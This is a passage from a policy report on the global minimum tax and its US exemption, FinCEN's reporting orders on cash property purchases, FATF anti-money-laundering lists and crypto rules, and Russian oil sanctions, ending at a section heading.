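*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper published in July 2026, estimates the tax's effects by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The covered groups' tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The OECD found no significant fall in their investment or employment. It estimated from the rise in tax rates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue.

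This estimate relies on groups near the threshold. The largest multinationals have more subsidiaries and patents to move around, so the tax may have affected them differently.

The revenue was well below what the OECD had forecast. An earlier OECD paper, *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), estimated that the tax would eventually raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year, or 6.5% to 8.1% of corporate tax revenue, whereas the new estimate covers only the first year. The OECD has since cut its long-run forecast to between $91 billion and $155 billion a year, or 3.2% to 5.4% of corporate tax revenue. It attributes the change to newer data, better modelling and the current state of adoption, including the exemptions of January 2026.

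The OECD (2026) now expects profit shifting to be between 22.6% and 44.6% lower than if no country had adopted the tax, so more than half of it would continue. One reason is that 15% is still a low rate. A group that moves 100 of profit from a country with a 25% rate to a haven with a 5% rate used to save 20 in tax, and it still saves 10 under the minimum tax.

Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues from these figures in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the tax has failed. He says the early forecasts used old data that overstated profit shifting and assumed that nearly every country would join. He expects the harm to investment to come later, when the deduction for payroll and assets shrinks and the tax falls more heavily on real investment and jobs.

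Michel's most interesting objection is that each country could have taxed its own multinationals without a global agreement. He bases this on the OECD's data, in which tax rates rose most in groups whose home country applied the income inclusion rule. That is plausible for a single year, but over a longer period, a country that acted alone would give its multinationals a reason to move their headquarters to a country without the tax. The backstop rule is meant to remove that reason, and one year of data is too little to show how much it matters.

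Treasuries collected at least €79 billion in 2024 even though most countries had not joined. This is a partial success because raising revenue is an aggregate aim.

### The exemption for American groups

The United States is the most important country outside the system. On 20 January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order declaring that the 2021 deal had no force in the United States. It objected to the backstop rule, which would have let other countries tax American multinationals on profits earned elsewhere.

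Bruegel points out that the EU's market was large enough for it to apply the rule to American companies anyway. Congress then drafted Section 899, which would have put heavy withholding taxes on American income going to countries that did so. In June 2025 France and Germany accepted the American position, the G7 group of large economies announced a compromise, and Congress dropped Section 899. The United States had threatened a withholding tax in 2010 to make foreign banks report on their American clients, and this time it used a similar threat to exempt its companies from other countries' rules.

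The Inclusive Framework turned the compromise into a "side-by-side" system on 5 January 2026. The system, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), exempts a group from both the income inclusion rule and the backstop rule if its home country already has adequate minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. Only the United States has qualified so far, and its groups can claim the exemption for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

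American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes. If a haven charges one, an American subsidiary with 100 of profit there pays the missing 10 in tax, as any other group's subsidiary would.

The exemption for American companies matters in havens that don't charge the minimum tax themselves. The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at a minimum of 14%, but applies that minimum to their average rate across all foreign countries. An American group that earns 100 in a haven at 5% and 100 in another country at 25% has an average rate of 15%, so it owes no further US tax. A German group with the same profits would owe Germany 10, to bring the tax on its haven profits up to the 15% global minimum.

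This weakens the reason for havens to tax. Before 2026, a haven without a top-up tax was probably leaving money for another government to collect. Now it may be offering American groups a real saving. The OECD text blocks the most obvious response, taxing German groups and sparing American ones, because a domestic top-up tax loses its approved status if a country applies it selectively.

A haven would therefore have to give up the tax for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American groups book 600 of profit in a haven and European groups book 400. With a top-up tax the haven collects 150. Without one it collects 50, the European groups pay the same total as before, and the American groups save up to 60. The haven would have to attract another 2,000 of American profit to recover the lost 100. Giving up the tax would be a large risk for an established haven, but a country with few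 multinationals has much less revenue to lose.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much harm the arrangement does. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, fears a new race to the bottom on tax rates, and its *Under U.S. Pressure, OECD Agrees to Deal Allowing Continued Tax Abuse* calls the arrangement a "regrettable setback". *Global Minimum Tax in Flux* (2025), written by the Spanish research institute Funcas after the G7 compromise, predicted lower tax revenue in the EU and a disadvantage for European companies. Bruegel also sees an American advantage, but considers the outcome better than the likely alternative, in which the whole tax could have unravelled.

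American officials reject the charge of favouritism. Rebecca Burch, a Treasury official quoted in EY (2026), described the deal as recognition that the United States already taxes its companies' global income. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, argues that the American system may be stricter than the global minimum tax because its deductions and credits are less generous.

Michel adds that when the OECD left American groups out of its 2024 data, the estimated effect of the tax on tax rates went up. He infers that exempting them weakens the tax little. But those data come from before the exemption, when American groups still had to plan for the backstop rule in future years. They may shift more profit now that they are exempt.

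Staying out also costs the United States tax revenue, because American companies can subtract top-up taxes they pay abroad from their tax bill at home. The Tax Foundation has estimated that this will reduce American revenue by $64.3 billion over ten years, although companies will probably also report more of their income in the United States.

The Inclusive Framework has promised to review the arrangement by 2029. It will look for groups that move their headquarters to benefit from the exemption, and for profits that build up in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. If more countries get the same exemption as the United States before then, tax havens will have even less reason to collect the tax themselves.

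## Reporting on cash purchases of American homes

Some of the money that left tax havens after the Common Reporting Standard went into British property, and American property offered similar secrecy. In about 2007 a Delaware shell company bought a mansion in Washington for $15 million in cash. According to Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program*, even the sellers did not know who the buyer was. A decade later the *Washington Post* revealed that the buyer was Oleg Deripaska, a Russian oligarch close to Vladimir Putin.

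A mortgage made it harder to buy a home anonymously through a company. American banks have to find out who owns a company that wants to borrow, and must report suspicious behaviour to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN extended these duties to other mortgage lenders in 2012. But a "cash" purchase is any purchase without a loan, so no lender checked the buyer, and no one else in the sale had to. In 2001 Congress listed the people who handle property sales among those who should have anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN exempted them the next year, supposedly for a short time, and the exemption was still in place in 2016. The buyer's money usually came from a bank account, but a bank that processed a company's cheque would have struggled to tell who was behind the purchase.

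### The targeting orders

In January 2016 FinCEN announced two Geographic Targeting Orders, which can require extra reports from businesses in a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time. From 1 March, title insurers had to report the beneficial owners of companies that bought homes costing more than $3 million in Manhattan, or more than $1 million in Miami-Dade County, Florida, without a loan. Beneficial owners are the people who own or control a company, and the orders counted anyone with a stake of at least 25%.

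Title insurance compensates a buyer or lender if someone else turns out to have a claim on the property. FinCEN chose title insurers because they take part in nearly all sales and already had to file a form about large cash payments, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Through these insurers, FinCEN could learn about tens of thousands of buyers by supervising 29 companies.

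The first orders did not cover personal cheques or wire transfers, so a buyer could avoid a report by using either one. FinCEN renewed the orders repeatedly and added ordinary cheques in 2016. After Congress extended its powers, it added wire transfers and then virtual currency. It also widened the orders to 22 counties in nine states, and by late 2018 the threshold was $300,000 in all of them. The orders never covered purchases by trusts.

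### A large effect that came from missing data

Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, used home sales recorded by the property website Zillow to compare the weekly value of companies' cash purchases before and after the first order took effect. They found a sharp drop, which their working paper put at 66%, or $45 billion, according to Brookings.

The drop appeared across the country, although the 2016 orders covered only 14 counties. Hundtofte and Rantala found no large shift to uncovered counties or trusts. They were unsure why, but suggested that buyers might have feared a secret extension of the orders. That fear was reasonable, because FinCEN reportedly issued a confidential order to title insurers in 2018.

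If the result had held up, it would have been a case of negative leakage, in which a rule for a few cities changed behaviour everywhere. Senator Marco Rubio wanted to extend the programme nationwide. Officials from the FBI and federal prosecutors' offices told GAO that the orders had deterred money laundering.

Ali Ozdagli, an economist who discussed the study at a conference in 2018, doubted that the orders could have had so large an effect. FinCEN had found that about 30% of the reported purchases involved someone a bank had previously reported for suspicious activity. In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, Ozdagli asked why purchases had fallen so much if only 30% were suspicious, which would mean that most of the buyers who disappeared had no apparent reason to hide.

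Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, found that many of the companies that seemed to have disappeared were still buying homes. Zillow's data use a two-letter code for the type of buyer, such as "CO" for a company, and Hundtofte and Rantala had dropped every sale where this code was blank. It was blank for 46% of corporate buyers but for less than 1% of individuals. Blanks became much more common from the middle of 2016, just as the orders spread, so dropping these sales removed companies that were still buying.

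The code seems to have been added when the dataset was put together, and the blanks rose even more among sellers, who had nothing to report. This makes it less likely that buyers left the code blank on purpose to avoid a report. Collin and colleagues extended the earlier study's graph to the end of 2019 and found that corporate cash purchases had returned to their old level while the orders were still in force.

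Collin and colleagues instead identified companies by words in the buyer's name, such as "LLC" or "Inc". By this method, the corporate share of all sales between 2015 and 2019 was 13.9%, rather than 8%. They then compared 18 covered counties with counties that FinCEN had not yet covered, before and after each of three waves of orders, adjusting for differences in local income and house prices. If corporate cash purchases had grown by 2% in the covered counties and 10% in the others, for example, they would have estimated that the orders reduced these purchases by about 8%.

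The actual estimate was a fall of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18% fall to a 12% rise. Purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not affect, fell by about 6%. Collin and colleagues also ran 144 versions of the test, with different samples, controls and price ranges, and only four were statistically significant.

The first wave is the one possible exception. Corporate cash purchases in Manhattan and Miami-Dade fell by about 15% after the announcement, and purchases by companies from secretive states such as Delaware fell by about half. But these figures come from two unusual counties, and other kinds of purchase fell there too. Corporate cash purchases made up the same share of the money spent on homes as before.

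### The search for evasion

Buyers who wanted to stay anonymous had several ways round the orders, and Collin and colleagues looked for signs of each.

Buyers could have bought through a trust, but cash purchases by trusts did not rise after the orders, and in the first two counties they fell.

A company could also have avoided reporting by taking out a short mortgage from a lender that asked few questions. Collin and colleagues looked at corporate purchases with loans from foreign banks and from banks that American regulators had penalised since 2000. The number of purchases with foreign loans fell significantly, and the number with loans from penalised banks did not rise. They found some evidence that the total value of purchases with loans from penalised banks had risen, which was their strongest evidence that companies had switched to another way of buying.

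Cash buyers don't have to take out title insurance, so they could also have bought without an insurer. Only six of the covered counties had usable data on this, which was too few for the main method, but a plot showed no drop in the use of title companies.

The easiest way to test for avoidance was to look for sales clustered just below the price thresholds. In Miami in 2017, for example, the reporting threshold was $1 million. New York's "mansion tax", a 1% charge on homes that cost $1 million or more, has a similar cutoff, and the same Zillow data show a cluster of sales just below it. Collin and colleagues found no such cluster at any of FinCEN's five thresholds.

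They did not test directly whether purchases shifted to uncovered counties. But a large shift would have lowered purchases in covered counties relative to uncovered ones, and the main comparison would have shown it.

There was little leakage, but that doesn't mean the orders worked. People go to trouble to avoid a rule when complying would leave them worse off, as New York's house buyers did to save 1%. These orders seem to have failed among the buyers they covered, since there was no clear reduction for leakage to offset. The covered counties had more than 40% of the country's corporate cash purchases, so extending the same orders to the rest of the country would have more than doubled their coverage without making them work any better.

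### Weak enforcement or too few criminals

Collin and colleagues think money launderers ignored the orders because they had little to fear. Insurers had to report an owner's name but did not have to check it, so a buyer could give the name of a relative or an employee. That would have been easier than setting up a trust, and it would not have shown up in the tests for evasion.

Some insurers did not report at all. FinCEN had received 23,659 reports by August 2019, while Collin and colleagues counted at least 26,415 purchases that should have been reported. Their count excludes the covered counties in Texas, where sale prices are not public. FinCEN started its first examination of an insurer in July 2019, more than three years after the first order, and had no timetable for examining the other 28. It had been checking the reports it received, but not whether insurers had filed all the required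 reports.

The police were also slow to use the information. Police and prosecutors had requested all of FinCEN's earlier targeting orders, so they had a use for that data from the start. But FinCEN issued the property orders on its own initiative, and took more than two years to contact law enforcement agencies systematically. By 2020, officials knew of no case in which the reports had led to the seizure of a property.

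The rival explanation is that the orders did drive criminals away, but too few to affect the totals noticeably. If a tenth of corporate cash buyers were laundering money and the orders scared off half of them, purchases would fall by 5%. The study was precise enough to rule out a fall of two-thirds, but not to distinguish a fall of 5% from no change.

Collin and colleagues reply that the amount of suspicious money was large. Of the reported purchases, 37% involved someone who was also the subject of a suspicious activity report, and the FBI linked nearly 7% to its own cases. The first figure is weak evidence because banks often file such reports to protect themselves. The second is better, but both count only people who bought a home despite the orders. The FBI figure shows that some suspects were not deterred, but it can't be used to estimate how many others were.

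The weak enforcement is well documented and probably explains a large part of the American result, though a small deterrent effect is still possible. Ownership rules can work better. New registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had often used, fell by more than 70% when Britain made the partnerships name their owners. Brookings' *The UK's landmark effort to stop dirty money* also gives a hopeful account of Britain's newer register of foreign companies that own property, even though the agency that runs it has little capacity to check entries. Poor checking may therefore not be the whole explanation. One difference is that anyone can search the British register, whereas only the authorities see FinCEN's reports.

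### Information as the aim

FinCEN's official aims were to help investigators, to learn more about money laundering in property, and to prevent evasion of the existing rules. Brookings points out that deterrence was never a stated goal. It may even help with the first two aims if suspects keep buying, because a launderer who stays in the market and gives a real name is more useful to the police than one who leaves.

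The orders were modestly useful to investigators. Officials from six federal agencies and two task forces told GAO that they had used the reports, usually to add to an existing investigation. Each report listed the property and its owner on one form, information that could otherwise require a subpoena. But one task force counted only six to ten leads in about four years, and most agencies did not keep track. Investigations take years, so some of the benefit may have come after GAO's review. False names in the reports would hinder investigations as much as they would weaken deterrence.

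### The nationwide rule

FinCEN considered the orders effective where they applied and thought their main shortcoming was the limited area they covered. In August 2024 it adopted a permanent nationwide rule that had no minimum price and included trusts. FinCEN expected the rule to produce 800,000 to 850,000 reports a year and to cost $428 million to $690 million in the first year.

FinCEN (2025) postponed the reporting duty from December 2025 to 1 March 2026 and set the city orders to expire the day before. On 19 March, 18 days after the duty took effect, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the new rule in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), ending the reporting duty nationwide.

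FinCEN had relied mainly on its power to require reports of "any suspicious transaction". The court held that a whole class of purchases does not become suspicious just because some criminals use it. People also pay cash to save interest, and hold property through companies to limit their legal risks. FinCEN cited a newer figure of 42% for the overlap with suspicious activity reports, but the court answered that the figure came from areas FinCEN had picked for monitoring, and that banks might be reporting too much. FinCEN also relied on its power to make firms maintain "procedures", but the court did not think that power covered these reports.

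The city orders rested on a different, broader provision, which lets the Treasury require reports of any transaction in a particular area for 180 days at a time if it has reasonable grounds. On the court's reading, then, FinCEN had clearer authority to issue temporary orders for particular areas than to issue a permanent nationwide rule.

A federal court in Florida had upheld the nationwide rule a month earlier. FinCEN appealed the Texas decision on 11 May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026), and no one has to file reports under the rule while that decision stands. In an August brief, FinCEN argued that the Texas court had misapplied its own interpretation of the statute, according to MLex's *US judge 'misapplied' statutory interpretation in real estate rule, FinCEN says* (2026). The Florida case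 is also on appeal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has filed a brief against the rule there.

A 2021 law offered investigators another way to get the same names, by requiring most American companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN, whatever they were buying. The Treasury has since rolled back that requirement, and nearly two dozen states sued in October 2026 to restore it, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

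## Money-laundering standards, country lists and crypto-assets

The American exemption for people who handle property sales went against an international standard that estate agents should check their clients and report suspicious deals. The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, or disguising criminal income as legal income. The FATF has about 40 members, is not based on a treaty and has no power to punish a country. More than 200 countries and territories have still committed to its rules, which is why some people want a similar body for AI.

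### How the rules spread

The FATF's 40 recommendations set out what a country's laws should require. Banks, for example, must verify who their customers are, identify the beneficial owners of companies and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Countries outside the FATF join one of nine regional bodies, which apply the same recommendations to their own members.

About once a decade, a team of experts from other countries evaluates each country. The team usually has five members, including specialists in law, finance and policing, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). They study the country's laws, visit it, and rate its compliance with each recommendation on a four-step scale from non-compliant to compliant. Since 2014 evaluators have also rated how well the system works in practice.

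The FATF can put countries that do badly on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. A country on the grey list has promised to fix its weaknesses within an agreed time, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The black list is for countries that do not cooperate, and the FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them. By 2020 it had asked for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020).

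The FATF was blunter at first. In 2000 it listed 16 countries and territories within four months, and it added eight the following year. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised the process, and by 2006 the FATF had removed every name and suspended the process. The present system dates from 2010.

Grey-listing works through pressure from foreign banks and, unlike secondary sanctions, imposes no formal penalty. A small bank in Ghana usually sends and receives dollars through an account at a larger bank abroad, known as a correspondent bank. The larger bank has to watch that account for dirty money, and its regulator may fine it if it misses some. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank's estimate that a correspondent account normally costs up to £2,400 to maintain, and that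 enhanced checks add £7,000 to £20,000. If an account brings in £10,000 (an invented figure) and costs the full £2,400 to maintain, the extra checks turn a £7,600 profit into anything from a £600 profit to a £12,400 loss. Many banks would close the account, a practice they call de-risking.

Countries have a reason to cooperate with the FATF, because a country that ignores it becomes more expensive for foreign banks to deal with. The tax treaties of 2009, by contrast, rewarded havens that stayed out.

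### How much grey-listing costs a country

Economists disagree about whether banks pull back from listed countries, and by how much. Collin, Cook and Soramäki studied monthly counts of customer payments between countries from 2004 to mid-2014, using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a country was added to the list, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by 7% to 10%, while the number it sent did not change consistently. The fall seems to have taken a year or more to appear.

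Two findings fit poorly with the de-risking explanation. Collin and colleagues expected banks under strict regulators to pull back the most, but found no sign of it. Payments also fell by about as much when the FATF only published a country's weaknesses as when it asked members to consider the risks, so banks may have reacted simply to the country being listed. Payments to and from Iran and North Korea fell much further, by roughly 40% and 30%, but both countries were also under heavy sanctions.

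The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold. They studied up to 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and found that grey-listing reduced quarterly capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%).

Many other things affect these flows, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and a researcher who picks the control variables by hand may pick the ones that give a striking result. Kida and Paetzold instead chose from 2,842 candidates using lasso, a statistical method that keeps a variable only if it improves the prediction enough to justify including it. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and once to predict grey-listing, and their final regression controlled for every variable that either run selected.

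This deals with one source of error, but the data on grey-listing were thin. Only 28 countries in the main regression had been on the list, and the quarters around those listings made up about 0.7% of the observations. When Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on either side of the announcement, the estimate fell to 4.8%, and with four quarters it rose to 8.2%.

They also checked whether money had moved into informal channels. Money that crosses a border unrecorded tends to show up as a discrepancy in a country's balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world. The discrepancy grew slightly after grey-listing, but much too little to explain the fall in recorded inflows.

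Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used a similar method on a longer period and 45 grey-listed countries. They found that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, compared with about 7.5% in the IMF estimate. In a separate test, they found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the FATF published its decision, which suggests that the listing itself reduced inflows, beyond any effect of what banks already knew.

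Other researchers find no effect. Julia Morse, a political scientist who argues that the lists work through market pressure, had estimated that listing between 2010 and 2015 cut what a country's banks owed to foreigners by about 15%. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated her analysis and noticed that it had dropped every observation with a missing control variable, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries. The effect remained when they removed the controls and kept the same 10 countries, but disappeared when they included all 47. They also found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds. According to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a study of 126 countries by Balakina and colleagues also found no significant effect on capital flows.

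The test on all 47 countries also has a weakness, because it used no controls and other changes in the same years could have hidden a real effect. But it does show that Morse's estimate depended on a small and unusual group. The most likely result seems to be a modest fall in inflows through formal channels. The newest study found such a fall, concentrated in emerging economies that are open to trade and foreign capital, and it covers more listed countries than any other study that used extensive controls. The IMF figure is probably too high for a typical country.

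### Laws changed more than crime

Governments can act on a threat even if its effects would be small. Morse found that countries on the list became more likely to make financing terrorism a crime, as the FATF's standards require. Industry groups and officials in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for new laws because they feared a listing. Some of this change happens because a country must complete an agreed plan of reforms to leave the grey list. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left that way in October 2025 (FATF, 2025).

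Technical compliance with the 40 recommendations, which mostly measures whether a country has the right laws and institutions, has improved nearly everywhere. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index*, a yearly ranking of money-laundering risk, reports a gain of 12 percentage points since 2013.

Authorities still intercept, seize or confiscate only 0.1% to 1.1% of criminal money, according to estimates cited by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) in *No Country for Dirty Money?*. They also cite an estimate that criminals launder $2.7 trillion a year, so even the higher share would be only about $30 billion. One consulting firm estimates that complying with the rules costs $200 billion to $400 billion a year. Comparing these figures understates the rules' benefits, because it leaves out crimes deterred because the money would have been too hard to launder.

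Fracassi and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing countries that the FATF had just evaluated with countries still waiting for an evaluation. Simply comparing countries with better and worse controls would mislead, because rich countries have both better controls and less crime. Using the evaluation schedule helps because the FATF sets the order years ahead, largely according to when it last evaluated each country, and countries make more than 85% of their improvements during the three years that begin with the evaluation report.

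Fracassi and colleagues found that recorded money-laundering cases rose by 31% after an evaluation (37% in another version of their abstract). They found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. The rules may still reduce crime, because crime statistics are poor, four years may be too short, and stricter controls could lower the amount of crime while raising the share that the police discover. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that evaluations lead the authorities to catch more launderers.

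Part of the difficulty is that the FATF spent years checking laws without defining success. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a study of evaluations between 2003 and 2012, concluded that the objectives were too vague to assess reliably whether countries had met them. The evaluation round that produced its first reports in October 2025, on Belgium and Malaysia, gives more weight to results.

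### The burden on poor countries

Countries on the lists tend to be poorer than average. Fracassi and colleagues found that wealth and size largely determine how well a country complies, probably because a small country needs many of the same supervisors, databases and investigators as a large one.

The financial damage can also outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the grey list. Banks that have closed correspondent accounts have to repeat their checks before reopening them, and may decide not to. Kida and Paetzold warn that a sudden loss of inflows could push a vulnerable country into a balance-of-payments crisis, in which it runs short of foreign currency.

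Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared each listed country with a weighted mix of similar unlisted countries. Listing lowered GDP per head in a third of the countries studied, but news of a major money-laundering case did no harm at the national level. A country may therefore lose more from being listed than from evidence that criminals use its banks.

Defenders of the system can reply that better controls also bring money in. In the four years after an evaluation, foreign direct investment, such as a foreign company's purchase of a factory, rose by about 8%. Trade fell by about 4%, but by less where a country's rules became more like those of its trading partners. These are averages over all evaluated countries, most of which were never put on a list, so they are weak evidence about the countries that bear the heaviest costs. Collin and colleagues add that banks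 may have been right to stop some of the payments that disappeared. They found no statistically significant fall in the money that migrants sent home.

The FATF has accepted part of the criticism. In 2024 it changed its procedures to give smaller economies some protection and to focus on larger ones. In February 2026 it added Kuwait, a rich country, to the grey list, along with Papua New Guinea (FATF, 2026).

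### Crypto exchanges and self-held wallets

The FATF's method relies on intermediaries, but crypto-assets can be transferred without them. A crypto-asset such as bitcoin is an entry in a shared public record called a blockchain, and whoever has the matching secret key can transfer it. Many owners leave their keys with an exchange, a company that trades crypto for ordinary money. Others keep their keys in a self-held wallet, which is software or a small device. They can send crypto to another self-held wallet anywhere in the world without any company handling the transfer.

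In 2018 the FATF extended its recommendations to crypto-asset exchanges and similar businesses. Countries must license or register these businesses, or ban them. Exchanges must identify their customers and, under the "Travel Rule", send the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer, as banks do with payments. Many of these firms will also have to report their customers' transactions to tax authorities.

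The rules do not bind the owner of a self-held wallet. An exchange can check a transfer between its customer and such a wallet, but it never sees a transfer between two self-held wallets. Another gap is decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain carries out trades or loans. The FATF's rules apply if a person controls the arrangement, but regulators struggle to identify that person. FATF (2026) reports that 44 of 142 jurisdictions apply their rules to decentralised finance, and that only two have licensed or registered any such arrangement.

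Coverage is incomplete even for exchanges. Evaluators have rated how well jurisdictions meet the crypto recommendation as follows.

| Rating | 2025 (138 jurisdictions) | 2026 (149 jurisdictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 40 | 51 |
| Partially compliant | 68 | 64 |
| Non-compliant | 29 | 33 |

Seven years after the FATF adopted the detailed rules, about a third of jurisdictions reach one of the top two ratings. Governments' own reports are more favourable. In the FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of the jurisdictions that answered the question said they had passed a Travel Rule law, but almost half of these had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under it. Evaluators found that only 43 of the 149 jurisdictions fully or mostly met the requirement on preventive measures, which includes the Travel Rule. The two figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because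 that requirement covers other duties too and some evaluations predate the new laws. The survey went unanswered by 58 jurisdictions, and the FATF assumes that they have made no progress.

### When one country's exchanges are covered and another's are not

Suppose Country A requires its crypto exchanges to identify their customers and Country B does not. A resident of A can open an account online with an exchange in B, without travelling or hiring a lawyer. A's regulator can't revoke that exchange's licence because it didn't issue it. Nershi (2020) argues in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* that one country's lax enforcement lets criminals everywhere continue to launder money.

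The gap also makes the rules harder to follow in Country A. An exchange there must send its customer's name with a transfer to B, but the exchange in B may have no system for receiving the name. The exchange in A can refuse the transfer and perhaps lose the customer, or let it through without the name reaching anyone. An exchange in B can also pose as an ordinary customer, open an account at an exchange in A, and route its own customers' trades through that account. The FATF advises exchanges to look for such accounts.

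More than a third of the jurisdictions with licensing systems now require at least some foreign exchanges to get a licence. This works if the exchange wants to advertise there or use local banks, but other exchanges can ignore the requirement unless the authorities find a way to block them.

Some governments have banned crypto businesses instead. The share of surveyed jurisdictions with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban removes the local companies that would have identified their customers. If residents then keep buying crypto through foreign exchanges or from each other, the authorities may know less than they would under licensing. The FATF warns that bans are hard to enforce, and evaluators rated only six of the 33 jurisdictions with a ban as largely compliant.

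There is some evidence that the rules work where they apply. According to Inkstick's *The Slow and Steady Regulation of Cryptocurrency*, records of crypto transactions suggest that exchanges in FATF countries screen their customers. To show how many customers have left for unregulated exchanges, the records would have to trace those customers.

### Cashing out

A thief with a million dollars in crypto in a self-held wallet cannot use it to pay most landlords or buy a car. Most criminals eventually need ordinary money, and they usually get it through an exchange or broker that has a bank account. Because blockchains are public, an exchange can use tracing software to check whether coins from an anonymous wallet passed through a known theft or scam, then freeze them and report the customer. A country that supervises its exchanges well can therefore make stolen crypto harder to spend there,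 even though it has no control over the wallets.

Some of this control extends to self-held wallets. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset that a company promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Some issuers can freeze a coin even in a self-held wallet, and the FATF wants issuers to have that ability. The owner of a stablecoin therefore still depends on an intermediary, whereas no company can freeze bitcoin in a self-held wallet.

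Criminals can avoid the cash-out points by using brokers who trade privately, exchanges in countries with lax rules, or services that mix many people's coins to hide their origin. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in crypto from the exchange Bybit. Authorities had recovered only 3.8% of it by June, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*. Investigators could trace many of the transfers on public blockchains, but they needed a company willing and able to freeze the coins before the thieves moved them again.

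The bottleneck will also weaken if more people accept crypto as payment. A drug supplier who takes stablecoins and pays his own suppliers in them does not need an exchange for those deals. The payments leave a public record, but no bank or exchange has to identify him.

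## Sanctions on Russian oil and on banks that deal with Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments tried to use two bottlenecks against it. The first was the shipping and insurance services that most of its oil exports relied on. Russia replaced much of this within about two years by assembling tankers that did not need those services. The second was access to dollar banking, for which Russia has no replacement. But payments for Russian oil still get through, partly because the United States has been reluctant to block them.

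### How the price cap works

The United States, the EU and their allies stopped buying most of the oil that Russia exports by sea, so Russia sold more to India, Turkey and China. Western companies still insured, financed or carried much of that oil. The EU considered banning these services. But Russia had few tankers of its own, and FREE Policy Briefs' *The Case for a Transport Ban on Russian Oil* recounts that officials feared a ban would take Russian oil off the market and cause a price spike.

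The United States proposed a price cap on Russian crude, which the G7 countries and the EU introduced in December 2022. Western companies could provide services such as shipping and insurance for crude bound for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Shipowners and insurers had to refuse a voyage unless the trader gave them a written statement of the price, called an attestation. Western governments later closed European ports to tankers that broke the cap.

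The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income without reducing its exports. If oil sells for $90 a barrel and costs $10 to produce, Russia makes $80 on each barrel. Under the $60 cap it makes $50, so it still has a good reason to keep pumping.

All this depended on Russia's need for Western services. At first, more than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports relied on them, according to FREE Policy Briefs, and many of the tankers were insured in London.

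### The shadow fleet

The cap does not apply to oil shipped without any Western service, so Russia gathered a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that have no Western insurance and whose real owners are hard to identify. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, puts the reported cost of building the fleet at $14 billion and its revenue at about $85 billion a year, which means that about two months of revenue equals the cost.

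The International Group of P&I Clubs is an association of 12 insurers that cover most of the world's ships against oil spills and other liabilities. In 2024 it told a British inquiry that about 800 tankers had left its members for the shadow fleet, according to Insurance Journal. It called the oil price cap "increasingly unenforceable" and warned that more duties on Western firms would push more of the trade elsewhere. Its members had an interest in saying so, since they were losing customers and wanted less paperwork. But shipping data supported their account, showing that they covered only 16% of Russian cargoes in April 2024.

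The insurers also had no way to check the prices that traders attested to. Urals, Russia's main export crude, had traded far above the $60 price cap for months while Western-insured tankers were still carrying Russian oil, so some traders were presumably reporting false prices.

### Counting the Western share

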